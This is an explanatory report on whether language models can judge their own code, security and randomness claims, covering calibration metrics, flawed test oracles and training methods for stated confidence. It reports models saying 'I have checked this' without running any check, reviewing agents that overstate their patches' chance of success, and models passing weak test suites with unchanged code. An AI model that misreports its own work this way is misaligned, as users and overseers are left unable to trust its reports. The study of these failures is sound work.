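# How reliable language models are when they judge their own claims about correctness, security and randomness

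## What does it take to check a claim that something is correct, secure or random?

A language model is a program, trained on very large collections of prose and code, that writes text by continuing the text it receives. People now use these models to write software, suggest ways to protect systems from attackers, and generate passwords, keys and other values that should be unpredictable. The models often also state that the function they wrote handles every case, that a login page is safe, or that a password is random. A *self-assessment* is a model's statement about whether its own output is right. Some self-assessments include a probability, which lets researchers measure calibration, meaning whether, for example, claims given 80% turn out true about 80% of the time.

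Self-assessments take almost no effort, while testing, security review and proof take a lot, so it would be useful if people could rely on self-assessments. How to check whether they can depends on the claim, because "correct", "secure" and "random" require quite different evidence, even though all three can sound like general praise.

### How "I have checked this" gets onto the screen

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around the model picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text for the next token. This process produces both the code in a reply and the sentence after it. If the text already holds a request, a finished function and the words "I have", then "checked" or "tested" may well be a likely continuation.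 The process doesn't require a check to have taken place before either word appears.

Many models can now run checks because they work as agents, meaning that they act through tools. The model writes a request in a special format, and the surrounding software recognises it, runs a program and adds the output to the text from which the model continues. A test result obtained this way comes from a computer that executed the code. If the model later writes "all tests pass", that sentence is still generated text, so a reader who wants to know what happened should look at the tool's log.

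Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and as part of it they may trace a program on an example without running it. This can catch real errors, but a model that misread the task when it wrote the program may misread it again when it traces it.

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* distinguishes between a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that links the two. If a language model outputs "I have checked this" without running a tool, that statement is a claim without evidence.

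### Producing, judging and checking

A *verifiable claim* is one that some procedure independent of the model's opinion can confirm or refute, at least in part. Suppose someone asks a model for two factors of 8,051 and it answers 83 and 97. If it then says it is 95% sure the answer is right, that is a judgement. Multiplying 83 by 97 on a calculator is a check, because the result does not depend on the model's opinion. Asking a second model for its view is not a check, because it only gives another judgement, though perhaps a better one.

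A judge can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* means judging wrong or insecure work to be sound, and *false rejection* means judging sound work to be wrong or insecure. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time but accepts all 20 incorrect programs. A stricter judge that rejects 15 of the incorrect programs and 15 of the correct ones is also right 80% of the time, but it accepts only 5 incorrect programs, and half of its rejections are mistaken. Which judge is preferable depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with the programmer's time wasted by a false rejection.

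To count such errors, experimenters need an *oracle*, a procedure whose result they treat as the truth, such as a suite of tests hidden from the model or a program that checks proofs. Oracles can also be wrong. If the hidden tests miss a bug and the model rightly rejects the program, the experimenters will count that as a false rejection.

### Correct according to what?

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) gives the usual form, in which one condition, φ(x), defines the allowed inputs x, and another, ψ(x, y), defines how the output y must relate to x. The program is correct if, for every x that satisfies φ(x), it returns a y that satisfies ψ(x, y).

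A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is wrong under the Gregorian calendar, the one in general use, because 1900 was not a leap year. The same function is correct under the older Julian calendar, and under a specification that uses the Gregorian calendar but admits only the years 1901 to 2099. So whether a model is right to call the function correct depends on the specification, and if nobody has said which years the function must handle, the model's claim is neither true nor false.

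The year 1900 is a *witness*, a piece of evidence that lets other people check a claim with little work. Anyone who doubts that the function fails the Gregorian specification can run it on 1900 and compare the result with a calendar. Similarly, the factor 83 is a witness for the claim that 8,051 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). One division confirms this, whether the factor came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

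*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, which return a witness with each answer so that a separate checker can accept or reject the pair. For example, when asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, the algorithm returns 12 together with the integers 1 and −2, because 12 = 1 × 84 − 2 × 36. The checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide 1 × 84 − 2 × 36, which is 12, so no common divisor can exceed 12. Nobody has to inspect the program that found the answer. The checker might have a bug, but it is short, and *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* points out about its own software library that an error goes undetected only if the algorithm gives a wrong answer and the checker also fails to reject the bad witness. A witness shows that the output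 is correct for one input, but not that the program will get the next input right.

### Why "there is a flaw" is easier to establish than "there is none"

A claim that a whole program is correct covers all "the computations that may be evoked by this program", as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it in his working note *EWD268*. One failing input is enough to refute the claim, but even a million passing inputs don't show that the program is correct on the inputs that weren't tested.

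Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every one to be right. This is why he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p<sup>N</sup>. For 100 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, that probability is about 37%.

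Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the remark, points out that trying every input does prove correctness when the set of inputs is finite and small enough. For example, 199 runs are enough to check a leap-year function for every year from 1901 to 2099. For larger sets, someone has to reason about all the inputs at once from the way the program works, which Dijkstra called taking the structure of the mechanism into account. Formal proof is the strict version of this, though *The HACMS program* cautions that the result does not carry over to a system that violates the proof's assumptions.

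Arithmetic has the same asymmetry. One factor is enough to show that 8,051 is composite, but showing by trial division that 8,053 is prime takes 24 divisions, one for every prime up to 89. Mathematicians have shorter proofs of primality for large numbers, so a claim that something doesn't exist can sometimes have a short proof too. But such a proof depends on a theorem, and for most software, nobody has such a theorem.

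### Secure against whom?

A claim that a system is secure means that no attack in a stated class succeeds. For example, a function might compare a visitor's 16-character code with a secret code, where each character is one of 16 symbols, and stop at the first mismatch. The function is correct because it accepts the right code and nothing else. An attacker who sees only "yes" or "no" faces 16<sup>16</sup> possible codes, about 18 billion billion. An attacker who can also measure the response time precisely learns how many leading characters were right, and can find the code one character at a time in at most 256 guesses. The function and its specification are the same in both cases, and only the class of attacks differs.

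No single input could have shown this function to be secure, because a claim of security covers everything an opponent might try. Even a mathematical proof covers only the class of attacks it addresses. In the late 1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a competition for a new encryption standard. One candidate, DFC, came with proofs of security against certain kinds of attack under a certain mathematical model. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers then applied attacks from outside that model to reduced versions of DFC, and DFC's designers conceded that provable security is no panacea outside its domain.

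Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful break-in shows that a system was insecure, but a long period without one does not show that it was secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes people who call it unsafe. Testers can replace "secure" with a list of goals they can observe, but an attacker may then do something the list omits. Proofs of security start from assumptions about the attacker, and these may be false. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers cannot solve some mathematical problem in feasible time, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake, but no observation will ever reveal it if the proof wrongly assumes that attackers can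 obtain the file of scrambled passwords.

This makes a model's verdicts on security hard to grade. A break-in may expose a false acceptance, but a false rejection such as "this is insecure because it lacks measure X" can stand indefinitely, because no observation shows that the system was safe without X. It is better to ask for a witness, a concrete example that demonstrates the flaw. For instance, a tester can check the claim "this input makes the server return another customer's records" in a few minutes on a copy of the server. A verdict of "insecure" that comes with a working attack deserves far more weight than the verdict alone.

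### Random in what sense?

When a language model calls a value random, it is making a claim about how the value was produced, so even a complete inspection of the value may tell us nothing about whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* compares a coin that lands heads after an ordinary toss with a coin that someone has placed heads up. The outcomes are identical, but only the first came about by chance. In 1951, von Neumann wrote in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* that "there is no such thing as a random number", only methods of producing random numbers.

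Mathematicians also call a sequence random when, roughly, it lacks any pattern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls product randomness. This sense is important in statistics, but it is not enough for passwords and keys, because a patternless sequence can still be public. The RAND Corporation printed a large table of random digits in 1955, and a password copied from it would be a poor one because an attacker can own the same book. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* makes the same point about statistical tests, which establish that an output looks random but not whether an attacker can reproduce it.

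Security engineers therefore define randomness by unpredictability. According to the NIST standard *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), unpredictability depends on the quality of the source when the bits come from a physical source such as thermal noise, and on whether an adversary can break the algorithm when the bits come from an algorithm.

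Most software gets its random bits at least partly from a deterministic generator, which computes a long stream of bits from a secret starting value called a *seed*. The same seed always gives the same stream. The generator is *cryptographically secure* if an attacker with realistic computing power, who has seen any number of earlier bits but not the seed, can guess the next bit with at most a negligible advantage over chance. Even a secure generator's output is predictable if the attacker can guess the seed. For example, a program that seeds its generator with the current second of the day has only 86,400 possible seeds, and an attacker can try them all in moments.

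*Min-entropy* measures how hard a value is to guess. If the likeliest value has probability p<sub>max</sub>, the min-entropy in bits is

H = −log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>max</sub>

For a fair coin, p<sub>max</sub> is 0.5 and H is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 85% of the time, H is −log<sub>2</sub> 0.85, or about 0.23 bit. The second coin's Shannon entropy, a more familiar measure that averages over all outcomes, is about 0.61 bit. Barker and colleagues use min-entropy because an attacker guesses the most likely outcome first, so Shannon entropy overstates how hard the coin is to predict.

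Min-entropy adds up over independent tosses. A key made from 128 tosses of the fair coin has 128 bits of min-entropy. The same number of tosses of the 85% coin gives about 30 bits, so an attacker who guesses "all heads" has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, compared with one in 2<sup>128</sup> for the fair coin. Reaching 128 bits with the biased coin would take 546 tosses.

A coin with a known bias can still produce fair results. Von Neumann's method is to toss it twice, start again if the two results match, and otherwise keep the first. With the 85% coin, heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%, so the kept results are exactly even. About three pairs in four are discarded. The method works for any bias, provided that the bias stays constant and the tosses are independent, which depends on the coin and how someone tosses it.

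## How is a model's confidence compared with the truth?

Grading a model's self-assessments requires a confidence for each answer and an oracle's verdict on the same answer. Researchers can obtain the confidence and score it against the verdict in several ways, and different methods can rank the same models differently. For code, the verdict is often the least reliable part, because it usually comes from a test suite written for another purpose.

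### Getting a number out of a model

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation uses the token probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Their product is the probability of the whole answer given the question, and it shrinks with length. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 99% each has a total probability of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, even if every token is right. Researchers therefore often use the average of the token probabilities, or their geometric mean, which removes the effect of length.

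Averaging a model's token probabilities can hide the one place where it was unsure. Suppose a patch (a small change to an existing program) has 200 tokens. The model gives 199 of them a probability of 99.9%, but gives only 40% to the remaining one, the choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to". The average is 99.6%, while the minimum is 40%. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such scores on 14 open models that fixed bugs, fixed vulnerabilities and revised code after a reviewer's comment. Real patches also had a few improbable tokens among many near-certain ones. The minimum was better than the averages at ranking correct patches above incorrect ones for both kinds of fix, but the averages were better for revisions after a reviewer's comment. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that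 a programmer can satisfy a comment in several ways, so a token may be improbable only because other tokens would have worked just as well.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, so a common mistake can get a high probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that when a model reasons before answering, its answer is typically fixed by the time the reasoning ends, so the tokens of the final answer get high probabilities even when the reasoning was wrong. Users of commercial services may also be unable to see the probabilities.

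In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to the token "true". This removes most of the uncertainty about wording, because the model chooses between two words rather than among all the ways of writing a function. However, it requires a second run of the model, and if the model misunderstands the task in the same way both times, the probability of "true" will be high for a wrong answer.

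Any chat user can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage may not match the model's token probabilities. Neither measure is better for every model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that the stated percentages were more inflated and worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tian and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

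A model's stated percentages can also contradict each other, and an experimenter can detect this without knowing the right answers. Damani and colleagues asked a model the same question many times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It often exceeded 100% on questions unlike those in the model's training, even for a model they had trained to state accurate probabilities.

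Finally, an experimenter can ask a model the same question, say, ten times and count how many answers agree. This takes ten times as much computation, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as agreement. Numbers are easy to compare, but two programs can look different and behave identically, so the experimenter may have to run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Agreement reflects only the uncertainty that makes answers vary. If a model writes ten leap-year functions and they all treat 1900 as a leap year, the functions agree perfectly even though they are all wrong under the Gregorian calendar.

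### Scoring the numbers

Suppose a model has written N patches and given patch i a confidence of q<sub>i</sub>. The oracle's verdict a<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the patch passed and 0 if it failed.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups the patches into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. In each bin b, which holds n<sub>b</sub> patches, it takes the gap between the share that passed and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

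ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |pass rate<sub>b</sub> − average confidence<sub>b</sub>|

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and verdict:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (q<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Lower is better for both. Neither measures discrimination on its own, meaning the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For that, researchers use the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of passing patches above it against the share of failing patches above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half:

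AUROC = P(q<sub>pass</sub> > q<sub>fail</sub>) + ½ P(q<sub>pass</sub> = q<sub>fail</sub>)

An AUROC of 1 means that every passing patch outranks every failing one, and 0.5 is what random confidences would achieve.

In a hypothetical set of 100 patches, 25 pass, and Model A gives every patch a 75% chance of passing. All patches fall in one bin, where the confidence is 0.75 and the pass rate is 0.25, so the ECE is 0.50. The Brier score is 0.25 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.75 × 0.75<sup>2</sup> = 0.4375. Every comparison between a passing and a failing patch is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

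Model B gives 90% confidence to 40 patches, of which 20 pass, and 65% to the other 60, of which 5 pass. The gaps between confidence and pass rate are 0.40 in the first bin and about 0.567 in the second, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.567 = 0.50, the same as Model A's. The 25 passing and 75 failing patches form 25 × 75 = 1,875 pairs. The passing patch has the higher confidence in 20 × 55 = 1,100 of them, and 675 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,100 + 337.5) / 1,875, or about 0.77.

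Model C gives every patch 25%.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 75% | 0.50 | 0.4375 | 0.50 |
| Model B: 90% or 65% | 0.50 | 0.4025 | 0.77 |
| Model C: always 25% | 0.00 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score of the three, but its confidence scores don't help separate good patches from bad ones. A programmer with time to review only 40 patches would find 20 of the 25 good ones by reviewing those that Model B marked 90%. With Model A or Model C, the programmer would have to choose at random and could expect to find 10.

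Model B separates passing patches from failing ones better than Model C does, but its overconfidence gives it a worse Brier score. The score is the sum of two parts, and lower is better. The first part measures how far the confidences are from the pass rates, and is 0.257 for Model B and 0 for Model C. The second measures how mixed the passing and failing patches are at each confidence level, and is 0.146 for Model B and 0.1875 for Model C.

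ECE has other weaknesses. Small samples produce gaps by chance, since a bin with four patches can only show a pass rate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which is why Lin and colleagues also report the Brier score. ECE can also improve when a model merely becomes more accurate. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.65 if it is right 30% of the time and 0.15 if it is right 80% of the time, although it is no better at recognising its mistakes. Ma and colleagues therefore also report the gap in only those bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. (Their values are often larger than the ECE, so they must be averaging over those bins alone.) When they trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems, the ECE of its token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, which on its own would suggest better calibration, but the gap in the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

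### When the tests are wrong

All three measures use the oracle's verdict as the truth. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked how far that is justified for ordinary test suites. They took 212 small changes that human programmers had made to eight open-source C projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. They gave three models the old file and a description of each change, asked each model once for a patch, and ran the project's own tests where they could. Two doctoral students then compared every patch with the human one and traced it by hand on inputs that triggered the bug.

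OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best. Its patches passed 124 of the 143 test suites that Chong and colleagues could run on them, or 87%, but the inspectors judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct, or 33%. Nine of those 69 were for a project with no tests, so at most 60 of the 124 patches that passed were correct, and at least 64 were wrong. The worst case was FFmpeg, where GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 of the test suites run, but the inspectors accepted only 10 of its 75 patches.

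This happens because programmers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the project's suite checks that the old features still work but never exercises the bug. A model can pass such a suite by changing nothing, and GPT-4o returned the code unchanged in 15 cases. Human inspectors also make mistakes. For the parser generator Bison, they approved 10 GPT-4o patches, but only 5 patches passed the tests and only 4 had no suite to run. At least one approved patch must therefore have failed its tests or not compiled.

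Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real problems in open-source repositories, and AI companies long used it to report progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 27.6% of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. Choosing problems that models failed helps find tests that are too strict but is a poor way to find ones that are too lenient, so the audit doesn't measure how many wrong solutions the benchmark accepts.

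OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, after leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI ran the models' attempts and failure traces through an analysis pipeline to flag likely flaws in the tasks. Such flaws account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 10% of tasks were impossible to pass, they would make up about an eighth of the failures of a model that passes 23% of tasks, but half the failures of a model that passes 80%. A strong model that was rightly confident in its answers to those tasks would look badly overconfident, because the benchmark would count them as failures.

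The effect on measured calibration is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of patches that are really correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and f the share of wrong patches that they accept. The share that passes is then

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Suppose that 25 of the 100 patches in the example are correct, and that the tests accept two thirds of the wrong ones. Then 75 patches pass. Model A, which gives every patch 75%, appears calibrated, while Model C, whose confidence matches the share of patches that are correct, appears underconfident by 50 points. Tests that are too strict have the opposite effect. If 75 of the 100 patches are correct and a model gives each one 75%, but the tests reject a third of the correct ones, only 50 pass and the model appears overconfident by 25 points.

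Test errors can also move AUROC in either direction. Suppose the tests wrongly accept 15 of Model B's 75 bad patches. Its measured ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.35, so it looks better calibrated than it is. If the 15 are spread evenly over its bad patches, its measured AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.67. If all 15 are among the patches it marked 90%, its measured AUROC rises to 0.90. This rise seems quite possible, because a patch that looks right may both get a high confidence rating from the model and pass a weak test suite.

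Even without errors in the tests, the choice of oracle can change how well calibrated a model appears. Lin and colleagues graded vulnerability fixes by Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, in several ways. Only 9.7% were identical to the human fix, but 72.9% cleared the original static analysis warning without triggering a new one. A model that gave every fix 73% confidence would be well calibrated by the second standard but overconfident by about 63 points by the first. Neither standard measures exactly what a user wants to know, because requiring an exact match rejects good fixes that are written differently, and a static check can pass a fix that breaks something else.

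Even with a correct oracle, results can mislead if the problems are unrepresentative. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce the original human fix for some SWE-bench Verified problems, apparently because they had seen it in training. Chong and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in FFmpeg, where GPT-4o solved 7 of 45 tasks dated before its training data ended and 3 of 30 dated after, but these numbers are too small to prove much. A model could be well calibrated on problems it has seen and overconfident on new ones.

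### Rescaling a score after the fact

If a model's confidences are consistently inflated, someone can deflate them. The usual method for code is *Platt scaling*, which takes patches with known verdicts and fits two numbers, w and b, so that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w × score + b)</sup>)

matches the verdicts as closely as possible. The same formula then converts the scores of new patches into probabilities.

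Rescaling can repair calibration, but it can't add discrimination that the original score lacked. For Model B, the fit would turn 90% into 50% and 65% into about 8%. Its ECE would drop to zero and its Brier score would fall from 0.40 to about 0.15. Its AUROC would stay at 0.77, because the formula keeps the patches in the same order as long as w is positive. For Model A, the only possible correction is to turn every 75% into 25%, which makes it identical to Model C.

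Lin and colleagues rescaled the average token probability of vulnerability fixes, using the static check as the oracle, and 11 of the 14 models ended up with nearly the same confidence for every patch. The average contained so little information that the fit could do no better than return the overall pass rate, as Model C does. The minimum token probability worked better. For ordinary bug fixes, it gave an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08 after rescaling, with confidences spread over five to nine of the ten bins.

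It worked much less well for revisions that answered a reviewer's comment, where the ECE mostly stayed above 0.14. Lin and colleagues think that different kinds of revision need different corrections, so they grouped similar examples and fitted a separate formula to each group. For CodeLlama-70B, this cut the ECE from 0.21 to 0.10 when a revision counted as correct only if it exactly matched the human one. The gains on the two repair tasks were small. They chose the grouping that did best on the calibration measures, which would make the results look better than they should if they made that choice on the test patches. The original correction may also have failed on reviewers' comments for a simpler reason, which is that the examples used for fitting came from a different collection. For the two repair tasks, they came from the same benchmark as the test patches.

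A formula fitted on one set of problems may not hold on another, because the relation between scores and success can change. Suppose someone fits the formula to Model A's scores in the example, then applies it to easy tasks where 95% of the model's patches are right. The rescaled confidence would be 25% each time, which is 70 points too low, while the original 75% would have been only 20 points too low. Faults in the oracle also distort the fit. If the tests used for fitting accept wrong patches, the rescaled number estimates the chance that a patch will pass those tests, which may be far higher than the chance that it is correct.

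### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Developers train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence, so a lucky guess gets full marks.

Damani and colleagues changed the score. Their method, RLCR, makes the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

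reward = a − (q − a)<sup>2</sup>

where a is again 1 or 0. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The penalty (q − a)<sup>2</sup> is (1 − q)<sup>2</sup> with probability p and q<sup>2</sup> with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out, the expected reward is

p<sup>2</sup> − (q − p)<sup>2</sup>

Under this scoring rule, a model gets the highest average score by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is 25%, stating 25% scores 0.0625 on average, while stating 75% scores −0.1875.

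The reward needs both parts, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The form of the penalty also matters. The logarithmic penalty, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn more, at zero.

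Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Ordinary training produced a model that was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The accuracy and the ECE add up to 100%, as they would if the model always claimed to be certain. With RLCR, the model was right 62.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, so calibration improved greatly and discrimination improved less. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence.

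On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model only to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. On those other sets, both did much better than the model with ordinary training, which had an ECE of 0.46. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR carries over slightly better because one model both solves the problem and judges the solution, or because it reasons about its uncertainty in writing. The written reasoning cannot be the main reason, because telling the RLCR model to skip it raised its ECE on the other sets only to 0.26, and asking the ordinary model to add it lowered that model's ECE only to 0.39.

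RLCR did worse when Ma and colleagues applied it to code. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B with ordinary training solved 32.0% and had an ECE of 0.393. With RLCR the ECE fell to 0.231, but the model solved only 26.7%. This is consistent with the calculation above, which describes the best possible model rather than how training gets there. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals pull an overconfident model's parameters in opposite directions, because changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, and better calibration requires lowering it.

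Their method, DCPO, therefore uses the correctness of the answer to train only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the accuracy of the stated confidence to train only the tokens that state it. They also changed the target for the confidence. The model answers each question eight times during training. If two of the eight answers are right, the target for each answer is a blend of 25%, the share that were right, and that answer's own result of 0 or 100%. DCPO solved 31.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems with an ECE of 0.223, so it kept nearly all of the accuracy and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR.

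DCPO penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, not the squared difference. When the target is a single result, this does not reward honesty, and a model with a 25% chance of being right would do best by stating 0%. Blending the group's success rate into the target weakens this effect but does not remove it. The measured results are still good, perhaps because the group's rate is a much steadier target than one right or wrong answer. When Ma and colleagues left out the group's rate, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about two points.

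Later methods change where the confidence comes from as well as the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated percentage with a differentiable readout, a number that training can adjust directly instead of by trial and error on generated text.

Calibration still depends heavily on how hard the problems are. The DCPO model's ECE was 0.223 on LiveCodeBench but 0.034 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises of which it solved 94.7%. A model that stated 95% confidence in every answer would do about as well there. All the calibration figures above come from open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2025 or earlier. Anyone relying on the confidence of a model from the second half of 2026 would have to measure its calibration on tasks like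 their own, with an oracle they have checked.

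## Do models know when their code is wrong?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review and correct their own answers to reasoning problems. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the models struggled to do this without outside feedback, and their performance often got worse. Performance falls only if a model replaces more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse, so the models must have rejected many correct answers.

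Since then, models have begun to work as agents that can run tests. A failing test gives the model outside feedback, so the 2023 result doesn't show how well an agent with a working test suite can correct itself. But when the available tests pass or no tests cover the change, someone, often a model, still has to decide whether the finished code is right.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

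Kaddour and colleagues randomly sampled 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI first recommended and later audited. On average, a task requires changes to 107 lines in about four files. Three models from around the end of 2025 attempted the sampled tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

A separate agent running the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read files, search the code and look through the project's history, but not run anything. Before the work, it saw only the task and the repository. During the work, it saw the first 25, 50 or 75% of the other agent's steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and received one of two prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, its job was to review the patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. Under the adversarial prompt,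 its job was to find problems, such as unhandled edge cases, and to give an estimate only after looking for them.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, adversarial review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The ordinary reviews overestimated the chance of success by 34 to 55 percentage points and barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.55 for Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, close to the 0.5 expected from random estimates. For failing patches, 72% of the ordinary reviews gave at least a 70% chance of success.

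A forecaster who always predicted each model's overall success rate would have a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Opus 4.5. The ordinary reviews scored much worse, at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. The adversarial reviews and the estimates made before the work also scored worse than this forecaster for all three models.

The estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews for all three models, even though the agent had seen no patch. With so few successes, the differences could easily be chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviews did worse because a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. On a task involving a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent gave a 45%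 chance of success beforehand, noting that the setting's exact name would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewing agent gave 82% after seeing a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also write that calibration was worse after the work than before. Their figures support this only for GPT-5.2 Codex, whose expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.35 to 0.42. The error fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and hardly changed for Opus 4.5.

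The models' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. The average for Opus 4.5 went from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, which is below its real success rate. Its estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on attempts that failed, so a user could not use the drop to decide which attempts to stop early. GPT-5.2 Codex's drops had no clear relation to the outcome. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, because its estimates became better at separating successes from failures between the first two checkpoints (its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64).

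### What the adversarial prompt changed

The adversarial prompt improved calibration the most. It cut each model's average overestimate by 13 to 15 points, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52 because the agent took more steps.

In one case, a patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary review gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The adversarial review found that a later function would drop the field from the response and gave it a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. The adversarial review was more informative because it identified a specific problem that a programmer can check by opening that function.

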